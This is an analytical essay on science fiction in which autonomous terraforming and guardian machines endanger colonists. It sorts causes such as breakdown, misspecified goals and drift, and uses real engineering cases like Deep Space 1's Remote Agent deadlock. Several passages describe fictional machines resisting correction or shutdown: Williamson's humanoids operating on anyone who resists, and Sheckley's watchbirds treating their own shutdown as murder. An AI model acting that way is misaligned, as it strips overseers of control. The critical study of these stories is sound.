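# Terraforming Robots That Turn on Colonists: Machine Failure and Control in Science Fiction

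## The basic story and where it came from

Stories about terraforming robots that turn on colonists are a small branch of science fiction with a simple plot. People send machines ahead to a dead or hostile planet to thicken the air, warm the ground, find water, and then keep the planet habitable. Later, the machines begin to endanger the people living there, who are either new settlers or the descendants of earlier ones.

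*Terraforming* means changing a planet's air, temperature, water and soil so that people can live there. The machines in these stories are *autonomous*, meaning they choose their own actions for long periods without a person directing each step. Most are also *self-maintaining*, meaning the machine, or a system of machines, repairs itself and finds its own energy and materials. A few are *replicators*, machines that can build working copies of themselves from raw materials, as the automatic factories do in Philip K. Dick's story "Autofac" (1955). A *failure mode* is a particular way a system can go wrong. The term comes from engineering and suits fiction well, because stories that all end with a dead colony can differ in almost every other respect.

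Few works combine autonomous machines, terraforming and harm to colonists. Many of the best-known examples are similar stories about a factory that will not stop producing, a weapon system that keeps operating after its war ends, or an underground city whose upkeep fails.

### Why the machines work alone and the people cannot leave

The robots in these stories have to be autonomous for practical reasons. A radio signal takes roughly 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars, depending on the planets' positions, and more than four years to reach the nearest star, so nobody on Earth could steer a digger away from a cliff in time. The work is also slow. Kim Stanley Robinson's Mars trilogy (1992–1996) spreads it over generations, and in James White's *Second Ending* (1961) robots secretly terraform a planet of the star Fomalhaut over millions of years. Until the work is done, the planet would kill an unprotected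 supervisor. The designers therefore have to decide in advance when the machine should consider the work finished and what it should treat as a threat or a person, and they may die long before anyone learns whether they chose well.

The colonists, for their part, depend on the machines to survive. Chris Pak, a literary scholar who studies terraforming fiction, highlights an exchange about this in his chapter for Ellis and Humble's *Mythologies of Outer Space* (2024). In Arthur C. Clarke's *The Sands of Mars* (1951), a mayor on Mars partly accepts a comparison between his settlers and the American pioneers, but says the pioneers could breathe the air and find food when they landed. Martian settlers whose machines turn on them can't survive outside the colony and quite possibly have no ship home. In an ordinary killer-robot story, people can stop the robot by destroying it or shutting it off.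 Here, doing so may kill everyone faster than the robot would, because the robot makes the air.

### The word "terraform"

Jack Williamson coined the verb *terraform* in "Collision Orbit", a story published under the pen name Will Stewart in the July 1942 issue of *Astounding Science-Fiction*. In the *Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction*'s earliest quotation for the word, the owner of an asteroid two kilometres across hires a young "spatial engineer" to terraform it. The engineer sinks a shaft to the centre for an artificial-gravity plant, makes oxygen and water out of mineral oxides, and releases gases that trap the weak heat of the distant Sun. SF Encyclopedia's *Terraforming* describes this as part of a minor subplot. In the main plot, one corporation controls atomic energy, and through it the politics of the solar system, while the hero looks for a new energy source that would break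 its hold.

Human beings do the work in those first citations, with no hint of a treacherous machine. The *Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction*'s *terraforming* entry quotes a character who talks of landing "a terraforming crew". But in Williamson's "Minus Sign", printed that November, a "terraformer" is a device. The dictionary's *terraformer* entry quotes the passage where the characters reach it, going through a hidden doorway and down a guarded elevator to a room at the centre of gravity. The guard is presumably there to keep out other people. Within four months of the first appearance of "terraforming", then, science fiction already had a hidden, guarded machine that kept a small world habitable.

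Science fiction described terraforming before the word existed. In Olaf Stapledon's *Last and First Men* (1930), humans split the oceans of Venus into their elements to obtain oxygen. In H. G. Wells's earlier *The War of the Worlds* (1898), the Martian invaders bring a red weed that spreads across the English countryside. Pak (2016), in *Terraforming*, reads this as a reversal of the usual project, with Earth on its way to becoming a second Mars. Wells's humans are an early example of the people who "already live there" when someone else begins to engineer their planet.

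### Butler, Forster and their successors

Fear of the machines themselves has a separate origin. On 13 June 1863, *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius". The writer was Samuel Butler, who later wrote the satirical novel *Erewhon*. He had obtained a copy of *On the Origin of Species* shortly after reaching the colony. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter on nineteenth-century ideas about evolution and machinery, records that he had already published an anonymous dialogue about Darwin's theory in the same newspaper.

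Butler argued that machines descend from the lever much as animals descend from simpler forms, with usefulness to people taking the place of natural selection. People keep adding to the machines' "self-regulating, self-acting power", which he thought would in time make humanity the inferior race. He expected humans to become to machines what horses and dogs are to humans. They would probably live comfortably rather than be massacred, since the machines would need people to feed them, repair them and build new ones. Convenience would lead people into this servitude, as more of them each day spent their working lives tending machines. Butler concluded that every machine should be destroyed at once, and that if this was already impossible, the servitude had begun.

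The letter is at least half a joke (it ends by offering the subject free of charge to the local Philosophical Society), and the biology is loose. Watches do not inherit anything from clocks; watchmakers copy some features and change others. But Butler's point about dependence has lasted, and it describes the colonists' predicament exactly. A condition he attached to it has lasted too. He wrote that machines rely on people even to reproduce, *until* they develop reproductive organs of their own. A machine that can copy itself meets that condition, which removes Butler's main reason for expecting machines to treat people kindly. He returned to the theme in *Erewhon* (1872), where, in Pak's summary, a pastoral society has banned machines because their evolution seems to pose a threat.

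E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909) supplied the other half of the basic story, a machine that harms people without malice. Its characters live in small hexagonal rooms inside a worldwide system called the Machine, which provides their air, light, music, food and conversation. The story doesn't involve terraforming, but it is closely related because the inhabitants rely on an artificial environment that maintains itself through a Mending Apparatus.

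The Machine's decline begins with small faults. Vashti, who lectures on music, notices flaws in the music it supplies and complains to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus. According to Interesting Literature's *A Summary and Analysis of E. M. Forster's 'The Machine Stops'* (2021), the committee tells her that it will forward her complaint in its turn, other people get the same reply, and before long everyone has grown used to smelly bath water and defective poetry. Then the Mending Apparatus itself breaks down. This fault is different, because earlier faults had been temporary only while the apparatus was there to repair them. In the passage that HiLobrow's *The Machine Stops (9)* (2015) reprints, a speaker asks the public to wait patiently for the apparatus's "recovery" and to do without their beds in the meantime. His audience applauds from thousands of miles away, except for the sick,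 who have heard rumours that the euthanasia service has failed too.

Later stories resemble Butler's and Forster's, but direct borrowing is harder to show. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot" and depicted a robot uprising. American magazines then quickly published variations. In Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), robots built to protect people leave them nothing that they may safely do. In Dick's "Second Variety" (1953), self-building weapons left to run their own underground factories begin producing models that nobody ordered.

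In the *Star Trek: The Next Generation* episode "Home Soil" (1988), a laser drill kills an engineer at a terraforming station after a native life form takes control of it. The *Doctor Who* episode "Smile" (2017) is much closer to the basic story. Robots sent ahead to build a settlement, with orders to keep its people happy, kill colonists who grieve. The fullest treatment in a novel is Karl Schroeder's *Ventus* (2000), about a planet whose terraforming system does not acknowledge the people living there. The subject also appears in the game *Horizon Zero Dawn* (2017), and in *Per Aspera* (2020) the player is the artificial intelligence in charge of terraforming Mars. Capcom's *Pragmata* (2026) is a related game in which a hostile AI controls a lunar research station, but it involves no terraforming.

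### How small a part hostile machines play

Murderous robots are rare in terraforming fiction. Pak's study treats the genre as a long argument about ecology, colonialism and politics, including who has the right to alter a whole planet and who speaks for the land or for whatever already lives on it. The novels of the early 1950s, such as Clarke's and Robert Heinlein's *Farmer in the Sky* (1950), are optimistic stories about homesteading and independence from Earth. Others of the same decade, including Frederik Pohl and C. M. Kornbluth's *The Space Merchants*, portray colonisation as a failure or a swindle. In Robinson's later trilogy, the settlers argue over whether anyone should change Mars at all. When people in these books come to harm, the cause is usually a company, a government, other settlers or the weather.

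The works that Pak discusses do include advanced machinery, but it usually works as intended. Williamson returned to the theme in *Terraforming Earth* (2001), where a self-maintaining base on the Moon keeps producing human clones over geological time to resettle an Earth ruined by an impact. In Robert Reed's "A History of Terraforming" (2010), the ecology of Mars collapses twice, and the early terraformers conclude that living things are unreliable and that technology offers surer control. Joe Haldeman's "For White Hill" (1995) comes closest to a killer machine, with swarms of intelligent nanomachines that take apart human DNA and later sterilise the Earth, but these are an alien enemy's weapon and work as designed. Perhaps the most typical attitude appears in Terry Pratchett's *Strata* (1981), where a world-builder dismisses mere terraforming as something robots could do.

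Pak set out to write about environmentalism, so it is not surprising that his index has many entries for gardens and pastoral and none for robots, machines or artificial intelligence. His 2024 chapter, which divides the history into five periods from the scientific romances to the present, has no hostile terraforming machines either, but it has the same focus. The *SF Encyclopedia* entry is better evidence because its scope is wider. It covers some thirty works, and none of its descriptions mentions terraforming machines that attack the people they serve. However, a one-line description can leave out a subplot, and both sources deal mainly with print. Pak names film, television and games as areas for further research, and several of the clearest examples come from those media. The plot is rare in the novels and stories that critics usually discuss, but it may be less rare on screen.

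### Six causes of harm

The stories differ most in why the machine becomes dangerous. One cause is a *misspecified goal*, an instruction that the machine carries out correctly but that does not match what its makers wanted. Another is a *recognition failure*, in which the machine still serves or spares "humans" but does not count the people in front of it as human or authorised. A third is *drift*, a gradual change in a machine's design or aims over many repairs, copies or rounds of learning. One useful way to tell the causes apart is to ask what change would have saved the colonists.

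| Cause | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Breakdown | Forster, "The Machine Stops" (1909) | Something no longer works as designed, and mending it would end the danger. |
| Bad instructions (a misspecified goal) | "Smile" (2017) | Everything works, and only a different order would end the danger. |
| Failed recognition | *Ventus* (2000) | The same machine, with the same orders, would be safe if it counted these people as human or authorised. |
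| Drift | "Second Variety" (1953) | The machine as first built would not have done this. |
| Rebellion | *R.U.R.* (1920) | The machine understands what its makers want and opposes them for reasons of its own. |
| Human negligence | *Horizon Zero Dawn* (2017) | Somebody knew of the danger, or easily could have, and went ahead anyway. |

Many works pass more than one test. A machine is a case of both drift and rebellion if its aims have shifted over a hundred generations of copying and it now knowingly fights its makers. In "Second Variety," an army chose to let its weapons design their own successors, so negligence came before the drift. Negligence can accompany any of the other causes because it describes the people around the machine, whatever the machine itself did wrong. Forster's story is in the breakdown row because a working Mending Apparatus would have kept everyone alive. It could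 also go in the last row, since the Committee received the complaints and put them off.

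## Machines that break down

A machine breaks down when it stops doing what its designers built it to do, as Forster's Mending Apparatus did. Science-fiction writers have imagined three kinds of breakdown. In the first, a damaged part stops working. In the second, every part works, but two of the machine's rules conflict and it does something its designers never intended. In the third, parts that each pass their own tests combine to produce a result that nobody planned. A mechanic can repair the first kind by replacing the damaged part, but in the other two cases could take the whole machine apart without finding a faulty part.

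### Damage

In Stanisław Lem's "The Hunt" (1965), one of a series about a spaceship pilot named Pirx, a damaged mining robot on the Moon starts firing its laser at people. Pirx joins the hunt and comes face to face with the robot, but doesn't shoot because it is much faster than he is. Another team of hunters then mistakes him for the robot and fires a laser, hitting the rock next to him. The robot fires on their vehicle, and Pirx shoots the robot. He later decides that the robot had worked out it was not the target and had saved him deliberately, and he feels remorse.

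If Pirx is right, the damage left much of the robot's judgement intact, and "broken" describes it poorly. But Pirx has only one exchange of fire to go on, and the robot may simply have shot at whatever was shooting nearby.

Harlan Ellison's "Life Hutch" (1956) is simpler. A soldier reaches an emergency shelter in space, where a faulty maintenance robot attacks anything that moves, so he has to lie still among supplies meant to keep him alive. Both stories put people alongside a machine meant to be useful, in a place they can't easily leave, though neither involves terraforming.

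The weak point in both plots is how convenient the damage is. Most faults stop a machine. To make one dangerous in this way, a fault has to leave the power supply, motors and aim working and disable only whatever kept the machine pointed at rock or repairs. That is unlikely, though not absurd, since a mining laser is dangerous even when it works properly. In real accidents, the machine has usually not detected the person. In 1979, for example, the arm of a parts-retrieval machine killed Robert Williams, a worker at a Ford plant in Michigan.

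### Rule conflict: why Speedy runs in circles

Isaac Asimov began writing robot stories in 1940 partly out of impatience with robots that rebel. His own, in a remark that Roger Clarke, a writer on information technology, quotes, "were machines designed by engineers, not pseudo-men created by blasphemers". That year he and his editor, John W. Campbell, worked out the Three Laws of Robotics, and Asimov (1942), in *Runaround*, has an engineer tick them off on his gloved fingers. In slightly shortened form they are:

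1. A robot may not injure a human being, or let one come to harm by doing nothing.
2. A robot must obey human orders, unless they conflict with the First Law.
3. A robot must protect its own existence, unless that conflicts with the First or Second Law.

The engineers, Gregory Powell and Mike Donovan, have come to Mercury to see whether a mining station that has stood empty for ten years can reopen. The photocell banks that protect them from the Sun are failing, and the repair needs selenium. Donovan sends their one modern robot, Speedy, to a selenium pool seventeen miles away. Five hours later Speedy has not returned, and Donovan's map shows that the robot circled the pool four times in two hours. The men can't fetch him themselves because their suits protect them for only about twenty minutes in direct sunlight.

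Powell works out the cause. Each Law acts in the robot's brain as a force with a certain strength. An order to walk into danger normally produces a stronger force than self-protection does, so the robot goes. But Speedy's model is very expensive, so the manufacturer strengthened its Third Law, and Donovan gave the order casually, which made the Second Law's force weaker than usual. The danger is volcanic gas seeping out near the pool. It contains carbon monoxide, which at that temperature eats away iron, and a robot is mostly iron. The Third Law therefore pushes Speedy back harder as he gets closer to the pool.

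Asimov gives no figures, so these are invented. In this example, the danger is five at the pool and falls by one unit per mile, to zero at five miles. The Third Law pushes an ordinary robot away with a strength equal to the danger, and Speedy's strengthened Third Law pushes him twice as hard. At any distance, a normal order pulls a robot inward with a strength of 12, and a casual order with a strength of 6.

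| Miles from the pool | Push on an ordinary robot | Push on Speedy | Pull of the casual order | What Speedy does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 6 | Moves in |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 6 | Moves in |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 6 | Neither |
| 1 | 4 | 8 | 6 | Backs away |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 6 | Backs away |

At a distance of *r* miles, the push on Speedy is 2 × (5 − *r*), which equals 6 when *r* is 2. The danger drives him out when he is closer than two miles, and the order draws him back when he is farther away. With these numbers, neither change would have caused trouble alone. An ordinary robot given a casual order would reach the pool, because the order's pull of 6 is more than the greatest push the robot could feel, which is 5. Speedy would also reach the pool if given a normal order, because its pull of 12 is more than his greatest push of 10.

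The balance fixes Speedy's distance from the pool but not his direction, so he can be anywhere on a circle around it. He could stand still there, but Asimov keeps him moving by making him "drunk". Powell supposes that the balance has disrupted half the pathways in Speedy's brain, and when the men call him he answers with bits of Gilbert and Sullivan.

Donovan first tries to raise the danger. The men have two of the station's old robots throw jars of oxalic acid, which gives off carbon monoxide in the heat, and Speedy retreats. In the invented figures, one extra unit of danger makes the push 2 × (6 − *r*) and moves the balance out to three miles. But the gas drifts away and Speedy goes back to his old circle. Powell realises that working with the Second and Third Laws can only move the point of balance. So he walks out into the sunlight, too far to get back unaided, and calls for help. The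 First Law overrides the other two, and Speedy carries him into the shade. Donovan then sends Speedy to a different pool with orders to get the selenium at all costs, and Speedy returns in 42 minutes.

As Asimov words them, the Laws are a strict ranking in which any order outranks self-protection. A robot built to that wording would have walked into the gas. Speedy's makers gave the Laws weights instead, so a strong enough lower Law can hold off a weak higher one, and he breaks down because his brain follows these weights rather than the written ranking. The weights are a reasonable choice, because under a strict ranking a careless remark could destroy a machine that costs as much as a battleship.

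Nautilus' *Isaac Asimov Showed Us How to Avoid the AI Apocalypse* (2026) retells "Runaround" and attributes much of the trouble with the Laws to the lack of a universal definition of harm. That fairly describes many of Asimov's plots, but no one in this story is unsure what a word means. The goal wasn't misspecified either, because Donovan's order asked for exactly what he wanted.

### Interaction: "Ananke"

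Lem's "Ananke" (1971) is about a machine that is too careful. As Culture.pl's *Tales of Pirx the Pilot* recounts, Pirx is on Mars when a new type of ship, the *Ariel*, crashes while landing, and he joins the committee that investigates. He traces the disaster to the man who trained the ship's computer, a retired commander named Cornelius under whom Pirx once served. Cornelius was a perfectionist who tormented his crews over trivial details. His superiors stopped him from flying when they discovered his obsessive personality, but the same meticulousness made him seem a good choice to train computers. The computer learned to check things the way he did, and during the landing it attempted far more checks than it could process. Pirx accuses Cornelius by sending him the title of Edgar Allan Poe's story "Thou Art the Man", signed only as a member of the committee. Cornelius accepts responsibility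 and shoots himself.

Each part of this system is defensible. Checking a valve or a temperature is useful, and the computer is as fast as its specification requires. On a long cruise between planets, checking everything might never have caused trouble, but a landing allows only a fixed number of seconds, and the checks used them up.

Something similar had happened two years before Lem published the story. During the first Moon landing, in July 1969, a radar that the descent did not need overloaded Apollo 11's guidance computer with extra work. The programmers had ranked the computer's jobs in advance, so it dropped the less important ones and kept steering. Cornelius, by contrast, had in effect trained the *Ariel*'s computer to treat everything as important.

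### The Remote Agent deadlock

The best real comparison for these stories is probably a harmless fault that occurred during a NASA test in May 1999. NASA let artificial-intelligence software called the Remote Agent control Deep Space 1, a probe built to try out new technology. Spacecraft controllers normally write a detailed, timed list of commands, but they gave the Remote Agent goals for a period of time and let it choose the steps (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999, *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*). One component made plans, another (the Executive) carried them out by sending commands to the spacecraft, and a third diagnosed faults. Together they pointed the probe, photographed asteroids for navigation and ran the ion engine. The engineers also made sure that a single command, from the ground or from the probe's own fault protection, could disable the Remote Agent entirely.

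The software took control on the morning of Monday 17 May. At about 7 a.m. on Tuesday, it failed to shut down the ion engine as planned. The Executive had stopped issuing commands, although the rest of the software was running and the spacecraft was healthy.

The cause was a *deadlock*, in which two tasks running at the same time each wait for the other. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, print the few lines of code responsible. They go wrong like this:

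1. The first task looks at a counter to see whether a signal has arrived while it was busy. None has, so it prepares to go to sleep until one does.
2. In the instant before it sleeps, the second task sends the signal. The counter goes up, but the first task has already looked.
3. The first task goes to sleep and waits for a signal that has come and gone.
4. The second task waits for an answer, which the first will send only after it wakes up.

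The fix is to make the check and the sleep a single step that nothing can interrupt. Programmers call this a *critical section*, and someone had left it out of this code. The code failed only when the second task's signal arrived in the very short gap between the check and the sleep.

The engineers had found and fixed more than 800 bugs in the Remote Agent during six months of testing on cheap simulators. They then moved to test equipment that more closely resembled the spacecraft, where time was so scarce that they ran only ten tests in four weeks on one machine. JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* quotes team member Nicola Muscettola as saying they ran the program about 3,000 times on Earth without seeing this bug. The program still failed on its first flight, although by a standard rule of thumb, 3,000 clean runs put the chance of failure at less than about one in a thousand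 per run.

The 3,000 runs probably measured how often the fault occurred on the ground rather than in flight, though the deadlock in flight could also have been very bad luck. Testers can't choose the exact order in which simultaneous tasks run, and Havelund and colleagues point out that small differences in the surrounding system can change it. The ground copy also differed slightly from the spacecraft. On the first day, the planner followed a search path the team had never seen in testing, and the team later found that a file of asteroid targets on the probe differed from the one on the ground. Nayak and colleagues don't connect that difference to the deadlock, but testing on a copy can miss such differences.

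The designer of the Executive's programming language told the podcast CoRecursive that the language's structure ruled out deadlocks, and that a formal analysis had confirmed this. The proof held only if programmers used only the constructs that the language provided. One programmer couldn't get those to do what he needed, so he called a lower-level function, which bypassed the protection. The designer blames himself for never telling him not to do this. He was recalling these events many years later, and his account differs from NASA's papers on how the episode ended, but it is a believable account of how a sound proof can fail to cover the program that flies.

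The ground team left the stalled software running because the Executive could still accept simple commands, which they used to find out what it was waiting for. According to SpaceDaily, controllers halted the experiment at 4:10 p.m. on Tuesday. By late that afternoon the team knew the cause, and they soon had a correction ready. Mission managers refused to send it because they thought the deadlock was unlikely to recur in a short run, and because nobody had tested the correction enough to be sure it would not break something else. The team designed and tested a new six-hour plan overnight. They flew it on Friday with the faulty code still in place and a procedure ready in case the software stuck again, and completed the remaining 30 per cent of their objectives.

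Flying with a known bug was consistent with the caution of the previous months. As the flight approached, a board of senior engineers had rejected more and more proposed corrections, including six of the last ten, because every repair changes a tested system. Few stories about terraforming machines that repair themselves include anyone who can reject a repair.

### Are some accidents normal?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, that some systems will have accidents of this third kind no matter how well people run them.

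1. In any large system some parts will fail and some people will make mistakes, and nobody can reduce either to zero.
2. Some systems are *interactively complex*. Their parts affect one another in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see, so that two small failures can combine into something nobody understands at the time.
3. Some systems are *tightly coupled*. One step follows another quickly and in a fixed order, with little slack, so that trouble spreads before anyone can step in.
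4. In a system that is both, small failures will sooner or later combine, and the result will spread.
5. Extra safety devices cannot remove the problem, because they add parts and connections, and so new ways for things to combine. Better management can't remove it either. Complexity calls for people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tight coupling calls for strict central control, and an organisation can't fully have both.

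Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they are inherent in the system, not because they are common. He thought most accidents have more ordinary causes.

Researchers at Berkeley, among them Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, replied by studying organisations that seemed to defy the argument, such as the crews of American aircraft carriers and air traffic control. These run complex, tightly coupled operations every day with few disasters. The researchers credited constant training, overlapping checks and a habit of reporting mistakes. They also disputed the claim about management. A carrier's crew follows a strict hierarchy in quiet periods, but when the flight deck gets busy, authority passes to whoever knows most about the problem, and a junior sailor can stop a landing.

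Neither side can easily prove the other wrong. Perrow's theory predicts that an accident will happen but not when, so a long safe record doesn't refute it. The Berkeley group studied organisations that were already doing well, so it is hard to say how many others could copy them. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan tested both views against the history of American nuclear weapons. He had expected the record to support the Berkeley group but found enough near-disasters to side more with Perrow.

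The optimists' case is weaker still for a machine that works alone on another planet, because everything they recommend has to be done by people. An aircraft carrier has thousands of people aboard watching for problems. A terraforming system may run for centuries with nobody present, and the settlers who arrive later may understand it no better than Forster's characters understand their machine.

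Some of these systems are more tightly coupled than others, though. The air of a whole planet changes slowly, so a fault in a machine that makes it might leave people decades to respond, whereas the air in a small shelter could become dangerous within hours. Deep Space 1 was complex but loosely coupled, and its ion engine could shut down hours late without harming anything, while the *Ariel* had no slack. This suggests that an interaction fault is much more dangerous in a dome or a descending ship than in the machinery that is changing the planet.

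### Unforeseeable, or not looked for?

A breakdown is usually called "unanticipated" whether nobody could have foreseen it or nobody looked. The Remote Agent is unusually well documented on this point. In 1997, two years before the flight, Havelund and colleagues examined another part of the Executive with a *model checker*, a program that takes a simplified version of some software and tries every order in which its tasks could run, including orders too rare to appear in testing. They found five errors. One followed the same pattern as the fault that later blocked the Executive in flight, including the short gap between checking and sleeping, and they recommended the same fix.

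The researchers give two reasons why nobody extended the check to the rest of the Executive. They were trying out the method and had neither the responsibility nor the resources to examine all of the software, and a programmer wrote the faulty code after they had finished. After the flight, they tried to find the bug over a weekend without help from the team that had already found it. One group picked out about 700 lines of suspicious code, another modeled it, and by Sunday the model checker had reported the deadlock.

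Someone had foreseen this kind of fault, but finding the bug in advance would have been harder than the weekend search suggests. By that weekend, the searchers knew that the bug involved messages between the planner and the Executive, and some of them recognised the pattern from 1997. The earlier study had taken about twelve person-weeks to build a model of one part of the program. Checking the whole program would have taken much more work, for an experiment that the engineers could switch off with one command. Leaving the program unchecked was a reasonable risk for a probe with nobody aboard, but it would be a much worse one for an air supply.

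The fictional cases look similar. Anyone reading Cornelius's file could have asked what his habits would do to a computer during a landing, since those habits were the reason he no longer flew. Speedy's manufacturer knew that it had strengthened the Third Law, and must have known that people give orders in different tones of voice. The gas at the pool was a surprise, but Powell deduced it in a few minutes once he had a reason to think about it. Damage is different in that nobody can say when something will hit a mining robot, but a designer can easily foresee that something eventually will, and can arrange for the laser to switch off when it does.

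Some faults still appear only in use, and Muscettola gave this one as an example of why the team tested the software in space as well as on the ground. Engineers can afterward look for the same kind of fault in other software. According to *Mars Code* (2014), an article on a later Mars rover's software, developers used model checkers to search its more intricate parts for these timing errors and deadlocks.

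## Machines that follow bad instructions correctly

Repairs can't make a machine safe if its goal is misspecified, because it is already following its orders correctly and the orders are wrong. The fault is in the design, so the danger would remain even if a crew restored every part to its original specification.

The engineering definition of failure applies awkwardly to a machine that follows bad instructions correctly. *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (Scott and Yampolskiy, 2019) adopts a standard definition in which a system fails when it does not perform its expected function. A machine with bad instructions does what its specification describes, even though the people who wrote the specification expected something else. One of the paper's examples is Starbucks' scheduling software, which matched staffing to the business's hourly needs and gave workers erratic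 shifts.

Scott and Yampolskiy also sort failures by the stage at which the error enters: concept (whether the thing was a good idea at all), design, development, testing or operation. They repeat a common rule of thumb that an error costs ten times as much to fix at each later stage, so a mistake in the concept costs 10,000 times as much to correct once the machine is running. The rule is more folklore than measurement, but a misspecified goal is the kind of early error that doesn't show up until late.

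Four stories show how an order and a wish can come apart.

| Work | What the makers ordered | What they wanted | Where the two part |
|---|---|---|---|
| "With Folded Hands" (1947) | Serve and obey people, and guard them from harm | An end to war and suffering | Almost everything people enjoy carries some risk |
| "Watchbird" (1953) | Stop any living thing from violently ending another's life | Fewer murders | Surgery, fishing and farming fit the definition too |
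| "Scorched Earth" (2000) | Make this planet fit for the Gadmeer | A new home for a people facing extinction | Someone else has moved in |
| "Smile" (2017) | Keep the colonists happy | Colonists who live well | People who live well still need to grieve |

### Guarding people from harm

Williamson's "With Folded Hands" is set in an ordinary small town, with no terraforming, where a man named Underhill sells simple household machines. Small black robots called "humanoids" begin competing with him by offering their services free. They soon replace police officers and bank tellers and put Underhill out of business. Their Prime Directive is "to serve and obey and guard men from harm", and they forbid anything that might injure anyone. People who resist get a brain operation that leaves them content.

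Underhill's lodger, Sledge, turns out to have invented the humanoids. Sixty years earlier, on the planet Wing IV, he had discovered a new physical force, which led to a war that destroyed his world. He built the humanoids to help humanity and made sure that nobody could take control of them for their own ends. Both decisions were understandable after such a war, but together they meant that nobody, including Sledge, could correct the directive. He and Underhill aim a beam at Wing IV to stop the machines, but it fails. The humanoids operate on Sledge, who comes back cheerful, with no memory of his past. Underhill goes home and sits with folded hands because there is nothing left for him to do.

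Sledge might have saved everyone if he had ranked "obey" above "guard" in the directive. Asimov's Laws also put protection first, and a robot that set no limits on the First Law's ban on harm through inaction would create something like Williamson's town. Adding a duty to make people happy wouldn't help either, because the humanoids already use surgery to do that.

Williamson told the critic Larry McCaffery in 1991 that his working idea had been a perfect machine that proves "perfectly destructive". He later traced the story's mood to his infancy on a remote Mexican ranch, where his mother kept him too long in a crib because she was so afraid of the surroundings. He felt trapped by people he couldn't hate because he loved them. That may be why the humanoids, which kill nobody and succeed completely by their own measure, are so hard to fight.

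### Widening a definition

In Robert Sheckley's "Watchbird," flying machines police the United States by detecting the brain signals of people about to commit murder and stunning them before they can act. Some killers give off no signal, so the designers let the watchbirds learn from experience and share what they learn. The designers also define murder for them, roughly as the violent stopping of a living organism's functions.

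At first the watchbirds stop murders. Then they stop an executioner, a surgeon in the middle of an operation, and a man slaughtering cattle. Eventually they interfere with farming, because crops are also living organisms, and people face starvation. The watchbirds also come to count themselves as alive, so they treat switching one off as a kind of murder. The manufacturers respond with the Hawk, a fast armoured machine that hunts watchbirds and can also learn. In the closing lines, a Hawk discovers that there are other kinds of living things to kill.

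The aim the designers gave the watchbirds never changes, although the machines' learning makes the story look like a case of drift. "Living organism" covered cattle and wheat from the first day, and the watchbirds only learned to act on cases that the definition already included. A careful reader could have found most of those cases in an afternoon. The manufacturers miss this when they respond with the Hawk, another learning machine with a badly defined target.

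### A planet remade for someone else

"Scorched Earth", an episode of *Stargate SG-1*, is a true terraforming story. A team of explorers from Earth has helped the Enkarans, a displaced human people, settle on a new planet. A huge automated ship then starts burning its way across the land, replacing everything with a sulphur-based environment. The Gadmeer built the ship to carry what was needed to revive their species, which a stronger enemy was wiping out. The ship creates a humanoid spokesman, Lotan, who courteously explains that the work has to continue.

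Unlike the terraforming system in *Ventus*, this ship recognises that people live on the planet, but none of its instructions gives their lives enough weight. Colonel O'Neill, who leads the explorers, prepares to blow up the ship, which would wipe out the Gadmeer. In the end, Lotan finds the Enkarans' lost home planet in the ship's records, and the ship takes them there.

The Gadmeer's order may not have been a mistake. If they would have refused to live where the Enkarans had been killed, they left out a condition they cared about. If they would not have minded, the machine did what its makers wanted, and the Enkarans were in the position of Wells's humans, whose planet someone else had begun to engineer. Scott and Yampolskiy face the same difficulty with Chinese software that censors social media. They class it as a failure because many outsiders consider its effect harmful, even though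 its owners intend that effect. A goal is misspecified relative to somebody's wishes, which may not be those of the people in danger.

### How grief spreads in "Smile"

"Smile" has all three elements of the basic story: autonomous machines, a planet they prepare for settlement, and dead colonists. Its writer, Frank Cottrell-Boyce, named his robots, the Vardy, after his friend Andrew Vardy. *Doctor Who writer inspired by professor's swarm robotics research* (Foss, 2017) describes Andrew Vardy's work at Memorial University in Canada, where groups of small robots sort coloured pucks into clusters with no single robot in charge. The fictional Vardy are swarms of microbots that can correct a planet's air, lock together to form the walls of a city, and reduce a person to bones in moments. They communicate through Emojibots, robots whose faces display emoji, and everyone in the city wears a badge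 that shows their mood.

The Doctor, a time traveller, arrives with his student Bill Potts to find the city empty. They discover human skulls in a machine that grinds up calcium for the greenhouse. From the ship's log they eventually work out what happened, in an order that Tardis Wiki's *Smile (TV story)* sets out:

1. An old woman in the small team that was setting up the colony died of natural causes.
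2. The people around her grieved. The Vardy had orders to keep people happy, and nobody had programmed them to understand that people need to mourn, so they treated grief as a threat to happiness.
3. They removed the threat by killing the mourners.
4. Those deaths caused more grief, which caused more killing, until the whole team was dead.

The episode never explains how the Vardy measure happiness. One rule that would produce these killings is to keep the average mood of the living as high as possible. In an invented example, a contented person scores 8, a grieving person scores 2, and nine people are left after the old woman's death.

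| Round | People alive | Grieving | Average mood | Average just after the killing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2 | 6.7 | 8 |
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 5.4 | 8 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 | Nobody left |

Each killing lifts the average back to 8 until the news spreads. An order to maximise the *total* would have prevented the first killing, because killing two mourners lowers the total from 60 to 56, but it would also let the machines raise the total by adding any number of miserable people. Bill first guesses that a virus killed the team, and the deaths do spread like an epidemic. They multiply as long as each one leaves, on average, more than one new mourner, which is likely in a small group where everybody knows everybody.

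The designers had apparently thought about one feedback loop. The mood badges move to the wearer's back, and the Doctor supposes that this is because seeing your own mood might change it and set off a loop. But nobody had considered that a death would cause grief, which would lead to more deaths. Gizmodo's reviewer blames the killings on the fact that "someone didn't think for more than a few minutes while programming them". That is harsh but mostly fair, because the team included an old woman, whose death they could have foreseen. The colony ship's name, *Erehwon*, also hints at the flaw in the programming, since it recalls Butler's *Erewhon*, where people punish illness as a crime.

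The Doctor and Bill stay alive by smiling, which exploits a weakness in how the Vardy judge mood. But smiling doesn't always work. The colonist Goodthing keeps a fixed, painful smile while reporting several deaths, and the Vardy go after her anyway.

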